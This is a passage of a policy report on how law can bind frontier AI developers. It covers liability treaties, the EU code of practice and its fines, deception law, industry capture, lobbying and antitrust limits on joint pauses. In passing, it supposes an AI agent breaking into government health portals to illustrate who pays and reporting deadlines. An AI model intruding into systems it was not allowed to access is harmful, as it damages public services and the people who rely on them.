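The sinking of the tanker *Erika* off Brittany in December 1999 shows how the system works and where it falls short. Victims received compensation from a foreign shipowner's insurer and from the fund without having to prove fault. The owner's liability was limited to about €13 million, and the fund raised the total available to about €185 million. French courts later also held the oil company Total liable. Total had chartered the ship through a subsidiary, and the treaty did not protect it because the courts found it had been reckless.

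An AI treaty could let people sue a developer in their own country and require proof of insurance before a model enters the market. Under such a treaty, Australia could have sued OpenAI in an Australian court for the cost of investigating and repairing the damage from the intrusion into its Medicare portal, without showing that OpenAI had been careless.

The hard part is deciding who should pay. A tanker has one registered owner, and chemists can often match spilled oil to a ship. Harm from an AI agent may involve a developer, a company that adapted the model and a user who instructed it. The oil treaties resolved a milder version of this problem by making one party pay first, even if someone else was partly to blame. An AI treaty could make the developer pay first, at least for models that only the developer can run. This would be less fair to the developer of an open-weight model that a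 stranger had altered.

Caps make insurance affordable, but a developer that can lose at most $280 million has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. No insurer could compensate people for the gravest harms that frontier developers warn about, so liability can only supplement rules on testing and release.

### The EU's code of practice

For frontier models, the most developed route is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to general-purpose models broadly, while its third chapter, on safety and security, covers only the most powerful models, those that may pose systemic risks.

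Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. The European Commission has said that companies that do not sign may receive more requests for information. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Signing therefore gives a company more certainty about what the regulator expects, but does not make it immune from enforcement.

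More than 20 companies signed the code at the start, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories. The Act still applies to any of them that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, and a developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative there whom the Commission can contact.

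The safety chapter covers many of the same topics as the Seoul Commitments, and under both, the company sets the level of risk it will accept. But under the code, it must send its framework to the Commission's AI Office, which can question whether that level satisfies the Act. A company can leave the code, as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but it would still be legally required to assess and reduce systemic risks.

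The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, while the Act only forbids undue delay. A developer has two days to make a first report if its model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days if it contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach. If an OpenAI agent broke into a French health portal, OpenAI would probably have to report it within five days of learning of the agent's role.

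The duties in the Act have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine companies that break the rules or refuse to cooperate. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line. It is too early to tell how firmly the Commission will use these powers.

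The largest gap concerns models that a company has not released, because the Act mainly regulates models on the European market. A developer that plans to sell a model in Europe has some duties while training it, but one that keeps a dangerous model for its own research in California may have no duties to the Commission.

### Would the fine stop an early release?

The maximum fine for a developer of a general-purpose model is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, the maximum is about 11 days' revenue.

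Suppose a developer can release a model 90 days earlier by skipping tests that the Act requires. The model raises the developer's revenue by 25%, and half of the extra revenue is profit. Releasing early earns an extra profit of 90 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 11.25 days' revenue, slightly more than the maximum fine. If the developer thinks it has only a 50% chance of being fined that amount, the expected fine falls to about 5.5 days' revenue, and releasing early is profitable even if the model raises revenue by only 13%. These numbers are invented but not extreme for an industry in which a new model can attract customers quickly.

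Growth makes the maximum fine even smaller relative to current revenue, because the calculation uses turnover from the previous financial year. Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, so the Commission could fine it at most about $138 million in 2026. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was roughly $33 billion, or about $120 million a day, so the maximum fine would be little more than one day's revenue. A fine in 2027 would be based on 2026 revenue and could exceed $1 billion, so a slow investigation might lead to a more effective penalty.

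The power to take a model off the market is probably a stronger deterrent than a fine. If a developer earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, being shut out of that market for 55 days would lose it revenue equal to the maximum fine, and customers who switch to a rival may not return. But this power is harder to use, because European businesses would lose the model too. The Commission would find it easier to withdraw a new model with few users than one that hospitals and banks already relied on.

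### When a broken promise is deception

The Federal Trade Commission's power to act against deception can make a voluntary promise enforceable, even if the company never meant to accept a legal duty. Since 1983, the agency's policy has treated a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions, such as whether to buy a product. The agency does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone.

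Breaking a promise is usually deceptive only if the company's statement was misleading when it made or repeated it. For example, a developer misleads customers if its website still advertises that independent experts test every model before release after it has released one without that testing. A developer that openly announces a new policy before changing its conduct is in a much safer position. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause would therefore be hard to attack as deception, because the company published the change and its reasons.

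Vague promises rarely qualify, because a court may treat "we take safety seriously" as an opinion or aspiration that no reasonable customer would rely on as fact. Investors who sue must also show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to keep its public promises vague.

A developer may pay little for its first broken promise, but a second can lead to a very large fine, as happened to Facebook. The US Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of telling users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly allowing others to see it. In 2012 Facebook accepted an order that prohibited further deception. It paid no fine then, because the commission generally cannot impose one for a first deceptive statement. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. This was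 about 33 days' revenue, or three times the share of revenue that the AI Act allows as a fine.

A company can also be sued at home over promises about conduct abroad. In 1998 Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued Nike under state law over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' Asian factories. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that such statements could be advertising, even when Nike made them in letters and press releases to answer its critics. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million. California's voters then limited these lawsuits to people who had lost money or property because of the conduct they were challenging, so a member of the public without such a loss could no longer bring a case like Kasky's.

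The Federal Trade Commission can also act when an American company deceives customers in other countries, if important parts of the conduct took place in the United States. A foreign government can ask the Commission to act but cannot force it to, so other countries get only as much protection as the American government chooses to provide. Their own consumer laws may be more useful, because a developer that repeats a false safety claim to customers in Australia or Germany can face a case there.

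A country could combine some routes, for example by requiring foreign developers to carry insurance, report incidents by a deadline and accept arbitration as a condition of selling models to its residents. The table shows what each route would need.

| Route | Who accepts the duty | Who enforces it | What it would need for frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with an international body | The company | The body, through arbitrators or a tribunal | Something developers need that only the body can provide; contracts that cover the whole corporate group |
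| Operating agreement beside a treaty | States in one text, chosen companies in the other | The joint organisation and arbitrators | A project that developers want to join; national rules for those that stay out |
| Arbitration between private parties | The company | The other party, then national courts | Precise duties, published rulings, and a claimant with money and inside information |
| Liability treaty | States, which make companies liable | Injured people, in their own courts | A rule on who pays first; proof of insurance before a model is sold; caps high enough to matter |
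| Code with legal effects | The company, with a statute behind the code | A regulator | Fines larger than the gain from breaking the rules; power over unreleased models |
| Deception law | The company, by making a public promise | Consumer agencies, and sometimes customers or investors | Specific promises, and an agency willing to bring cases |

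## Does including companies weaken the rules?

A contract, code or treaty controls a company only as well as its wording allows, and companies often help write that wording. Critics worry about capture, in which companies shape the rules in ways that benefit themselves and harm the public. Frontier AI is too new to show whether giving companies a formal role makes capture more likely, but governments have tried several arrangements in other industries, keeping tobacco companies out, taking advice from chemical companies, and giving private security companies a share of the votes.

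### How a company can weaken a rule

Suppose governments are drafting a rule that a developer must stop training a model if outside testers find it can attack a power grid without human help, and developers have seats at the negotiations. The developers hold most of the test results, so they can show the drafters the tests in which models failed to carry out an attack and withhold the rest. They can propose small wording changes, such as "must consider stopping" for "must stop", which few people outside the room will notice. They can ask for another round of consultation and keep training while it runs. They can also offer a voluntary promise straight away, which gives ministers something to announce and makes a law seem less urgent.

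*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and regulators know less than the companies do. Officials who recognise this ask experts for help, but the companies that supply the expertise have a stake in the answer.

A company can influence a rule without capturing it. If a developer points out that a test gives false alarms and the drafters fix it, the public benefits too. To prove capture, a critic has to show that the rule would have served the public better without the company's involvement, but nobody can observe what that rule would have been. The next best method is to compare industries, although they also differ in many other ways.

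Excluding companies from an agreement does not prevent regulatory capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that the industry could capture a central government regulator even without corruption. Developers can also lobby the governments that negotiate a state-only treaty. The risk of including companies therefore depends on how much a formal seat adds to the influence they already have.

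### Tobacco companies kept out

The World Health Organization's tobacco convention took effect in February 2005 and had 183 parties by March 2026, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Overview of Key WHO FCTC Articles and their Guidelines for Implementation* (2026). Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial and other vested interests.

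The evidence for excluding the tobacco industry came largely from its own files. American lawsuits in the 1990s forced the companies to release millions of internal documents. In 2000 an expert committee used these documents to show the WHO that the companies had worked for years to undermine it. They had funded apparently independent groups to speak for them, and paid consultants who were working for the WHO at the time. The WHO's cancer agency spent about $2 million over ten years studying second-hand smoke, and Philip Morris planned to spend that much in a single year to counter the findings.

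In 2001, while governments were negotiating the convention, Philip Morris, British American Tobacco and Japan Tobacco also announced their own voluntary international marketing standards. Internal documents show that the companies had planned these standards as an alternative to the binding convention.

In November 2008, the parties adopted guidelines on Article 5.3. TobaccoTactics' *Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* quotes the guidelines' first principle, that the industry and public health have a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" of interests. The guidelines advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when regulation requires it, to make those meetings transparent, and to refuse partnerships and voluntary codes offered in place of law. Governments should still require the companies to hand over information about their products, so the industry can supply facts without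 helping to decide policy. GGTC (2025), a group that monitors tobacco industry interference, has collected national rules that implement the article, some with penalties and disclosure requirements.

About a third of the world's adults used tobacco in 2000, and about a fifth do now. It is less clear how much of the fall the convention caused. In 2019, Steven Hoffman and colleagues compared cigarette consumption before and after governments adopted the convention in 2003 and found no significant change in the rate of global decline. Consumption fell faster than expected in rich countries but was higher than expected in poorer ones, where tobacco companies had been looking for new customers. The study tested the convention as a whole, so it cannot show what Article 5.3 achieved by itself.

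Tobacco companies were easier to exclude than AI companies are, because cigarettes kill people who use them as intended and a finance ministry can set a tobacco tax without the industry's technical help. Most uses of AI are harmless, and governments still need developers' help to test the models.

The convention also shows that an industry can influence a treaty from inside a government. The Chinese state owns the world's largest cigarette maker, China National Tobacco Corporation, and the agency that runs the company has helped shape China's tobacco policy. Canada's planned stake in Cohere raises the same concern on a much smaller scale.

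### Chemical companies and the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the most successful treaty of this kind, relied heavily on industry. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, aerosols and electronics factories. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs.

DuPont resisted regulation for more than a decade. In 1975 it promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone, but it then disputed the evidence. It also looked for substitutes, but cut back the research around 1980, when new American rules seemed unlikely. By 1986 regulation looked likely again, and DuPont supported international limits. American producers preferred these to national rules, which would have left their European rivals free to sell CFCs.

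The protocol originally required industrial countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman refused a request from three US senators to honour the 1975 promise. Later that month, a panel of scientists reported that ozone was already thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. DuPont kept its promise only after governments had agreed limits, the evidence had become very hard to deny, and the company could expect to sell replacements.

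CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, so the company could afford to give them up. It also had the money and chemists to develop alternatives, which gave it an advantage over smaller producers.

Company engineers had an official role in the Montreal Protocol's technical panels, alongside experts from universities and governments. They assessed which uses of CFCs had a workable substitute and how soon factories could switch. The panels advised governments, which made the decisions. The protocol lets a two-thirds majority of governments tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits also bind the minority. In practice governments have agreed these changes by consensus, but a country that wanted to hold out knew the others could outvote it.

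Countries have now phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the protocol controls. In 2022, a UN scientific assessment projected that ozone over most of the world would recover to its 1980 level by around 2040.

The Montreal Protocol's record is worse where industry liked the alternatives less. Industrial countries were supposed to stop using methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2005, with a few exemptions. American strawberry growers argued that nothing else worked as well, and the US government obtained exemptions for them for more than a decade. Some replacements for CFCs also turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments had to amend the protocol in 2016 to phase them down.

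### A third of the board for private security companies

In September 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 people in Nisour Square in Baghdad. Governments, companies and human rights groups then negotiated a code of conduct for private security companies, and in 2013 they set up an association in Geneva to oversee it.

According to ICoCA's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025), the association has eight member governments, including the United States and Britain, 60 civil society groups and 177 companies. Governments, companies and civil society each have four of the 12 board seats, though one government seat was vacant in late 2025. The committee that deals with compliance has two members from each group, so companies cannot win a vote alone in either body.

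Companies also do not provide most of the association's funding. Their fees supplied about 39% of its revenue in 2024, and governments supplied about 54%. But the association has revenue of only about 1.8 million Swiss francs to cover companies that operate in 106 countries and territories, so it has to choose carefully which allegations to investigate on site.

In 2025, the association received nine complaints against security companies, had seven active concerns about compliance, and terminated no memberships. The figures don't show whether this is because members behave well, because the association persuades them to correct problems, or because it is reluctant to expel companies whose fees it needs. The association reports how many companies have joined and passed certification, but not whether their guards harm fewer people than other companies' guards do.

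An investigation at Barrick's North Mara gold mine in Tanzania shows the limits of the association's reach. UN experts had alleged human rights violations at the mine, where a certified company provides security. The association visited in December 2024, interviewed guards, managers, police and residents, and found no credible evidence against the security company. It had no authority to investigate the public police who also work around the mine. It gave its detailed report to the security company and Barrick.

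Customers provide much of the pressure to join. The US State Department has made membership a condition of some protective contracts, and Swiss law requires security companies that work abroad from Switzerland to sign up to the code. Governments could set a similar condition when they buy AI, although a ministry that depends on one developer's model would find it harder to stop buying from that developer.

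### Governments block the diamond industry's reform

The Kimberley Process began in 2003 to stop rebel groups from selling diamonds to pay for wars. Governments certify each shipment of rough diamonds and may trade only with other participants. News India Times' *India champions Diamond Trade and fairer rules at UN* reports that the scheme has 60 participants representing 86 countries and covers 99.8% of world production. The diamond industry and civil society groups attend as observers, but only governments vote.

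The scheme has sometimes punished governments. It removed the Republic of Congo in 2004 for exporting more diamonds than the country could plausibly mine, and readmitted it three years later. It suspended the Central African Republic in 2013, after rebels seized power, and lifted the last restrictions in 2024. These are serious sanctions because a suspended country loses nearly all of its legal market.

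The wars in Angola and Sierra Leone ended in 2002, before the Kimberley Process began, so the scheme may not explain the fall in conflict diamonds that supporters often claim, from as much as 15% of the trade in the 1990s to less than 1%. The figure also counts only diamonds that finance rebels, which excludes those from Zimbabwe's Marange fields, where soldiers killed miners in 2008. *Conflict diamond certification scheme unable and unwilling to reform* (2019), from the Belgian research institute IPIS, argued that certificates still gave buyers no guarantee against such abuses.

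Governments failed to agree on a wider definition of conflict diamonds in 2019, 2022 and 2025. IDEX Online's *WDC Chief* reports that in 2025 Western countries wanted to include violence by state forces, while many African producers said this would undermine their sovereignty. The industry's World Diamond Council had campaigned for reform and supported wording proposed by the African producers. According to IDEX Online's *Sunk*, the civil society coalition sided with the Western governments because it wanted state forces held accountable too.

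The president of the World Diamond Council asked again on 30 November 2026, at the opening session of that year's meeting in New Delhi. IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026) lists the four decisions governments took there, which concern funding, budgets and leadership, not the definition.

The rule that every participant must agree explains this deadlock better than capture by companies does. The industry wanted at least a modest reform, partly to reassure customers, and governments blocked it. If each of 60 participants had an independent 95% chance of accepting a reform, the chance that all of them would accept is 0.95⁶⁰, or less than 5%. If ten companies with the same chance of accepting also had a veto, it would fall below 3%. If a two-thirds majority were enough, the reform would almost certainly pass. Governments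 act in blocs rather than independently, so these figures are only illustrative, but each additional veto makes it harder to tighten a rule.

### The UN's attempts to regulate multinational companies

The UN has spent five decades trying to write general rules for companies. In the 1970s, developing countries pushed for a code of conduct for transnational corporations, partly because the American company ITT had tried to stop Salvador Allende from becoming president of Chile. Negotiators disagreed about whether the code should be binding and how far it should also protect companies from the countries where they invested. Western governments and business groups opposed strict duties. After the debt crisis of the 1980s, many developing countries came to care more about attracting foreign companies than restraining them. Governments gave up on the code in 1992, and the UN closed its centre on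 transnational corporations the next year.

In 2000 Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, launched the Global Compact, a voluntary scheme whose members promise to respect principles on human rights, labour, the environment and, since 2004, corruption. Members must report on their progress. The UN has removed thousands of companies for failing to report, but it does not check whether the others keep the principles. *“Bluewashing” the Firm?* (Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash, 2015) compared members with non-members among almost 3,000 American companies. Members did better on superficial measures, such as having a policy, but worse on measures that cost more to meet.

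The code of conduct had failed seven years before Annan proposed the Global Compact, so the Compact did not cause its failure. But the Compact may have made a new attempt at binding rules seem less necessary. In 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed guiding principles on business and human rights, which are also voluntary, and it did not vote to start negotiating a treaty until 2014.

Those negotiations continue. South Centre's *The UN Treaty on Business and Human Rights* (2026) says that the October 2025 session completed most of the technical preparations, and ESCR-Net's *UN treaty on business and human rights* (2026) reports that the chair wanted to finish within two years. But according to taz's *Menschenrechte in der Wirtschaft*, the next session, in October 2026, produced agreement only on a new timetable, with another draft due in February 2027.

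Governments still disagree about whether victims can sue in a company's home country, whether investment treaties take priority, whether the treaty should cover environmental damage, and which companies it should include. The EU, Britain and Brazil want it to apply to all companies, while China, South Africa and the Gulf states want it to apply only to transnational ones. taz reports that China and the Gulf states want to protect their state-owned companies. Companies have no vote, but their interests still influence the negotiations, as they did with diamonds.

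In November 2026, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called again for a binding treaty. He cited OECD figures showing that about 70% of large companies publicly commit to responsible conduct but only 10% commit to remedying harm they cause, according to ABC Color's *Alto comisionado de la ONU reclama que se obligue a empresas* (2026).

### What made the ozone treaty different

The table compares the arrangements on four features that may explain their results.

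| Arrangement | Could companies sell a safer substitute? | Was there a credible threat of law? | Who checked compliance? | Who voted on the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco convention | Hardly | Yes | Mostly governments, reporting on themselves | Governments |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes, within a few years | Yes | Governments reported production and trade; scientists measured the atmosphere | Governments, by two-thirds majority if necessary |
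| Security association | Yes, better-trained guards | In some countries | The association's staff and committees | Governments, companies and civil society |
| Kimberley Process | Yes, diamonds from elsewhere | Yes | Other participants, through visits and annual reports | Governments, by consensus |
| Global Compact | It depended on the company | No | Nobody; companies reported on themselves | Nobody voted on a company's conduct |

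Of the five arrangements compared, only the ozone treaty has a favourable answer in every column. Five cases are too few to show which feature mattered most, but DuPont's history suggests that a substitute is not enough without the threat of law, since the company cut back its research when the threat faded. The diamond scheme shows that government votes are of limited use when every government has a veto.

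Agreements that gave companies a formal role had both the best and the weakest results in the table. The ozone treaty used companies' expertise without giving them a vote, while the Global Compact relied on companies to report on themselves.

### How AI companies have influenced the rules

Campaigners have documented an unusually large lobbying effort in Brussels. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by the Dutch research and campaign group SOMO, says that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million in 2025 to influence EU technology rules. Technology companies lobbied on AI more than on any other subject in the first half of that year, according to the campaign groups' figures in MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025). These figures do not measure whether the lobbying changed the rules.

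The drafting process is easier to see in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission appointed 13 experts to write the code and invited comments from about 1,000 participants. An investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, found that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages", as Euronews (2025) reported. For instance, developers had separate workshops with the drafters. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach".

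The next draft was weaker in at least one respect. The drafters moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks every developer had to assess to a list of risks developers could choose to consider. This is consistent with capture, but the drafters may instead have decided that the AI Act did not support the earlier version.

Two other complaints concern how the code was drafted. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that campaigners were complaining to the European Ombudsman that consultancies the Commission had hired to help with the drafting had conflicts of interest. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argued that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process, when most participants could no longer change much.

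Most of these critics campaign for stricter rules. The companies did not get everything they wanted, since the final code kept its safety and security chapter and Meta refused to sign the code. Lobbying seems to have narrowed the code without making it meaningless.

Companies also sought delay. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) matches parts of the package with requests from technology companies. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the AI changes became law in July 2026 and postponed many duties for high-risk uses of AI from August 2026 to December 2027. These duties cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring rather than frontier models as such. Some European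 governments and manufacturers had also wanted a delay, so technology companies were not solely responsible for it.

American state laws show a similar weakening. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have let the state sue developers that failed to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. A year later, California adopted the milder SB 53, which relies mainly on developers' own safety frameworks. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After more lobbying, the governor negotiated a version closer to SB 53. It dropped the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

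AI companies do not all lobby in the same direction. Anthropic supported SB 53, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation. A rival group, whose funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose such candidates. This rivalry makes it harder for the industry to lobby as a bloc, as tobacco companies did. It also means lawmakers may hear mainly from two groups of wealthy companies and their investors.

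There is much less evidence about whether companies weakened commitments at the AI summits, where hosts usually negotiate texts in private. In Seoul in 2024, companies promised to set risk thresholds for when they would stop developing or deploying a model. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, leading developers instead promised to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. Lobbying might explain the change, but so might the priorities of the Indian hosts, who wanted AI to work for people who do not speak English.

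Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), and 15 named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, more than named direct advocacy. If a company persuades governments to discuss languages instead of stopping rules, it does not need to weaken a stopping rule later. Campaigners who compare successive drafts would miss this influence.

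### Does frontier AI resemble ozone or tobacco?

Frontier developers can offer safer substitutes for only some of their dangerous products. Nearly all customers would be just as happy with a model that refused to help design a virus, so developers can accept limits on biological weapons without losing much revenue. Limits on cyberattacks are harder to accept, because a model that is good at finding and fixing flaws in software is usually also good at exploiting them. A limit on general capability would be harder still, because customers pay for that capability. DuPont could give up 2% of its revenue, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of theirs from their leading models. Google is closer to DuPont's position because of its advertising business.

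The threat of law is real in Europe, where the Commission can now fine developers and withdraw models from the market. It is weaker in the United States, where President Trump opposes federal legislation. If developers behave as DuPont did, they will spend less on meeting a future safety standard when they think it will never be adopted.

Monitoring of frontier AI falls well short of monitoring under the ozone treaty. Officials could count the tonnes of CFCs leaving a limited number of factories, and scientists could measure the atmosphere without permission from producers such as DuPont. Governments could similarly count AI chips and measure the electricity that data centres use. But outsiders can learn what an unreleased model can do only if they have access to it, and for now that access depends largely on contracts with the developer.

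The Seoul Commitments, the White House Accord and the Paris Call each lack a body that can vote to tighten the rules. The companies therefore have no formal veto, but nobody can strengthen their promises without their consent. A frontier agreement could instead divide the work as the ozone treaty does. Developers' engineers would sit on a technical panel, publicly disclose their financial interests, and recommend how to test models. Governments would set the thresholds and could tighten them by majority vote.

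## May rival companies lawfully coordinate?

Lawyers might advise AI developers not to sign even a good safety agreement, because competition law (called antitrust law in the US) exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less. A promise to hold back a product can fall under this law even when the reason is safety.

### Why a promise to wait can be illegal

Suppose three phone makers agree that none of them will sell a better camera before June. Customers wait longer, and no company has to worry that a rival will release one first. An agreement among three AI developers to withhold their next models until June has the same form, whatever their motives.

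Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade", which courts read to mean unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must first prove an agreement, because a company that decides on its own to slow down does not break section 1. Courts condemn some agreements "per se", without considering any justification, including price fixing, dividing up customers and bare limits on output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, says that the choice between these tests would decide the outcome for an agreement to slow AI development. Customers who sue and win can recover three times their loss, and executives can go to prison in serious cases.

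In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Its examples include agreements to limit technical development, which describes a joint pause rather well. Such an agreement is still lawful if the companies can show that:

- it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress;
- consumers get a fair share of the benefit;
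- it restricts competition no more than necessary;
- it leaves substantial competition in the market.

The maximum fine is 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, more than three times the 3% that the AI Act allows for developers of general-purpose models.

The European Commission used this power in a case about car exhausts, which Loupia (2026) recalls in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel emissions better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the agreement. The carmakers had not fixed prices, but limiting technical development was enough to break the law. AI developers would be restraining themselves to protect the public rather than at its expense, but they would have to prove that under the four conditions.

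### From incident reports to a joint pause

The legal risk depends heavily on what the developers agree to do.

| Developers agree to | Legal risk | What could raise or lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Share reports of incidents and security flaws | Low | Higher if the reports reveal prices, customers or release plans |
| Use common tests for dangerous abilities | Low | Higher if the results commit a developer to act |
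| Meet common security standards | Low to moderate | Lower if small rivals can help to write the standards and nobody has to follow them |
| Release only models that pass a test | Moderate to high | Lower if independent experts set a narrow pass mark |
| Pause training or releases together | High | Much lower if a law requires the pause |

Information sharing is already common. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies use the Frontier Model Forum to share information about Chinese competitors that extract results from their models. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns. But according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the Justice Department has also argued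 that exchanging information, even aggregated data, can violate section 1 of the Sherman Act without any agreement on prices.

Uncertainty about antitrust law can prevent cooperation that a court would probably allow. A researcher who finds a flaw that affects a rival's model may need to warn the rival before attackers use it. Just Security, a legal policy journal, argues that the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts directly, and that slow legal reviews deter researchers from asking. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models already on the market. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, cites this limit as a possible effect of antitrust uncertainty, although the companies also had trade secrets to protect.

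Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* sets out the best-developed proposal for a joint pause. Under this proposal, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, which stop work on similar models. They investigate and reduce the danger, then resume work once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, ranks ways of arranging a pause by legal risk. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and orders the pauses, this is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still holds back another's product. A formal agreement among the developers is the riskiest. Felstead points out that the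 features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, also help a plaintiff prove that the companies agreed.

### Can safety justify a restraint?

The main authority against a safety defence is a 1978 Supreme Court case about an engineers' professional association that prohibited its members from competing on price. The association argued that cheap engineering could cause bridges and buildings to collapse. The court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition serves the public, and the engineers could not ask judges to decide otherwise for their own profession. Felstead thinks courts would probably be just as unwilling to accept that competition in AI is too dangerous.

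On the other side, US courts have long tolerated private safety standards, which also keep products off the market. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court acknowledged that a product standard is "implicitly an agreement not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase certain types of products". It accepted that such standards can benefit competition when experts set them on their merits, through procedures that keep out biased members. But in this case, makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire safety association's meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit, and the court refused them antitrust immunity.

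Another defence, which Loupia reports, is the doctrine of ancillary restraints, under which rivals may accept a limit on competition if a legitimate joint project reasonably needs it. For example, two developers that test each other's unreleased models might agree not to release them until the tests are finished. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) argues more broadly that joint work between AI developers can benefit consumers if it follows the right antitrust procedures.

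A pause on all frontier training looks like the engineers' case, because the companies would be arguing that competition itself is dangerous. A rule against releasing models that help novices make biological weapons looks more like a fire code, because it is narrow, outsiders can check compliance, and the companies can still compete on everything else. No court has ruled on either, and a developer's lawyers must consider the cost of years of litigation as well as the chance of winning.

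### Four lawful routes

The quickest route is for a company to describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department currently intends to sue. The FTC gives similar advice. Neither agency's reply prevents customers or state attorneys general from suing. The two agencies could also publish general guidance. They withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and opened a joint inquiry into the subject on 23 February 2026, according to the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University.

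In its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the technology policy think tank ITIF asked the agencies to restore a "safety zone" for information sharing that they had created for health care in 1996. The zone generally required data to be at least three months old. That rule could protect statistics on AI incidents but not an urgent warning about a new attack, so AI would need a different one.

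The second route is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the authorities of the project, customers who sue can recover only their actual losses rather than three times that amount. The act covers joint safety research well, but it does not generally cover agreements that restrict what each company researches on its own, as a pause is meant to do. A 2004 amendment gives similar protection to organisations that write standards, but not to the companies that take part in those organisations.

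The Defense Production Act offers much stronger protection. If the president finds a threat to national defence, which the act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure, the government can invite companies to draw up a voluntary agreement. The attorney general must find that no other agreement could achieve its purpose with less harm to competition. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence to antitrust claims, including private ones. In 2020 the government used the act to let rival suppliers of medical equipment coordinate during the COVID-19 pandemic. It could approve an AI agreement the same way, but this would protect companies only under American law.

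Finally, the government can order companies to act. Felstead argues that if a statute required developers to stop at a certain level of capability, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The EU's Court of Justice takes a similar view of national laws that leave companies no choice. Companies do not get this protection when a government merely encourages them to cooperate.

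### How governments let oil companies share supplies

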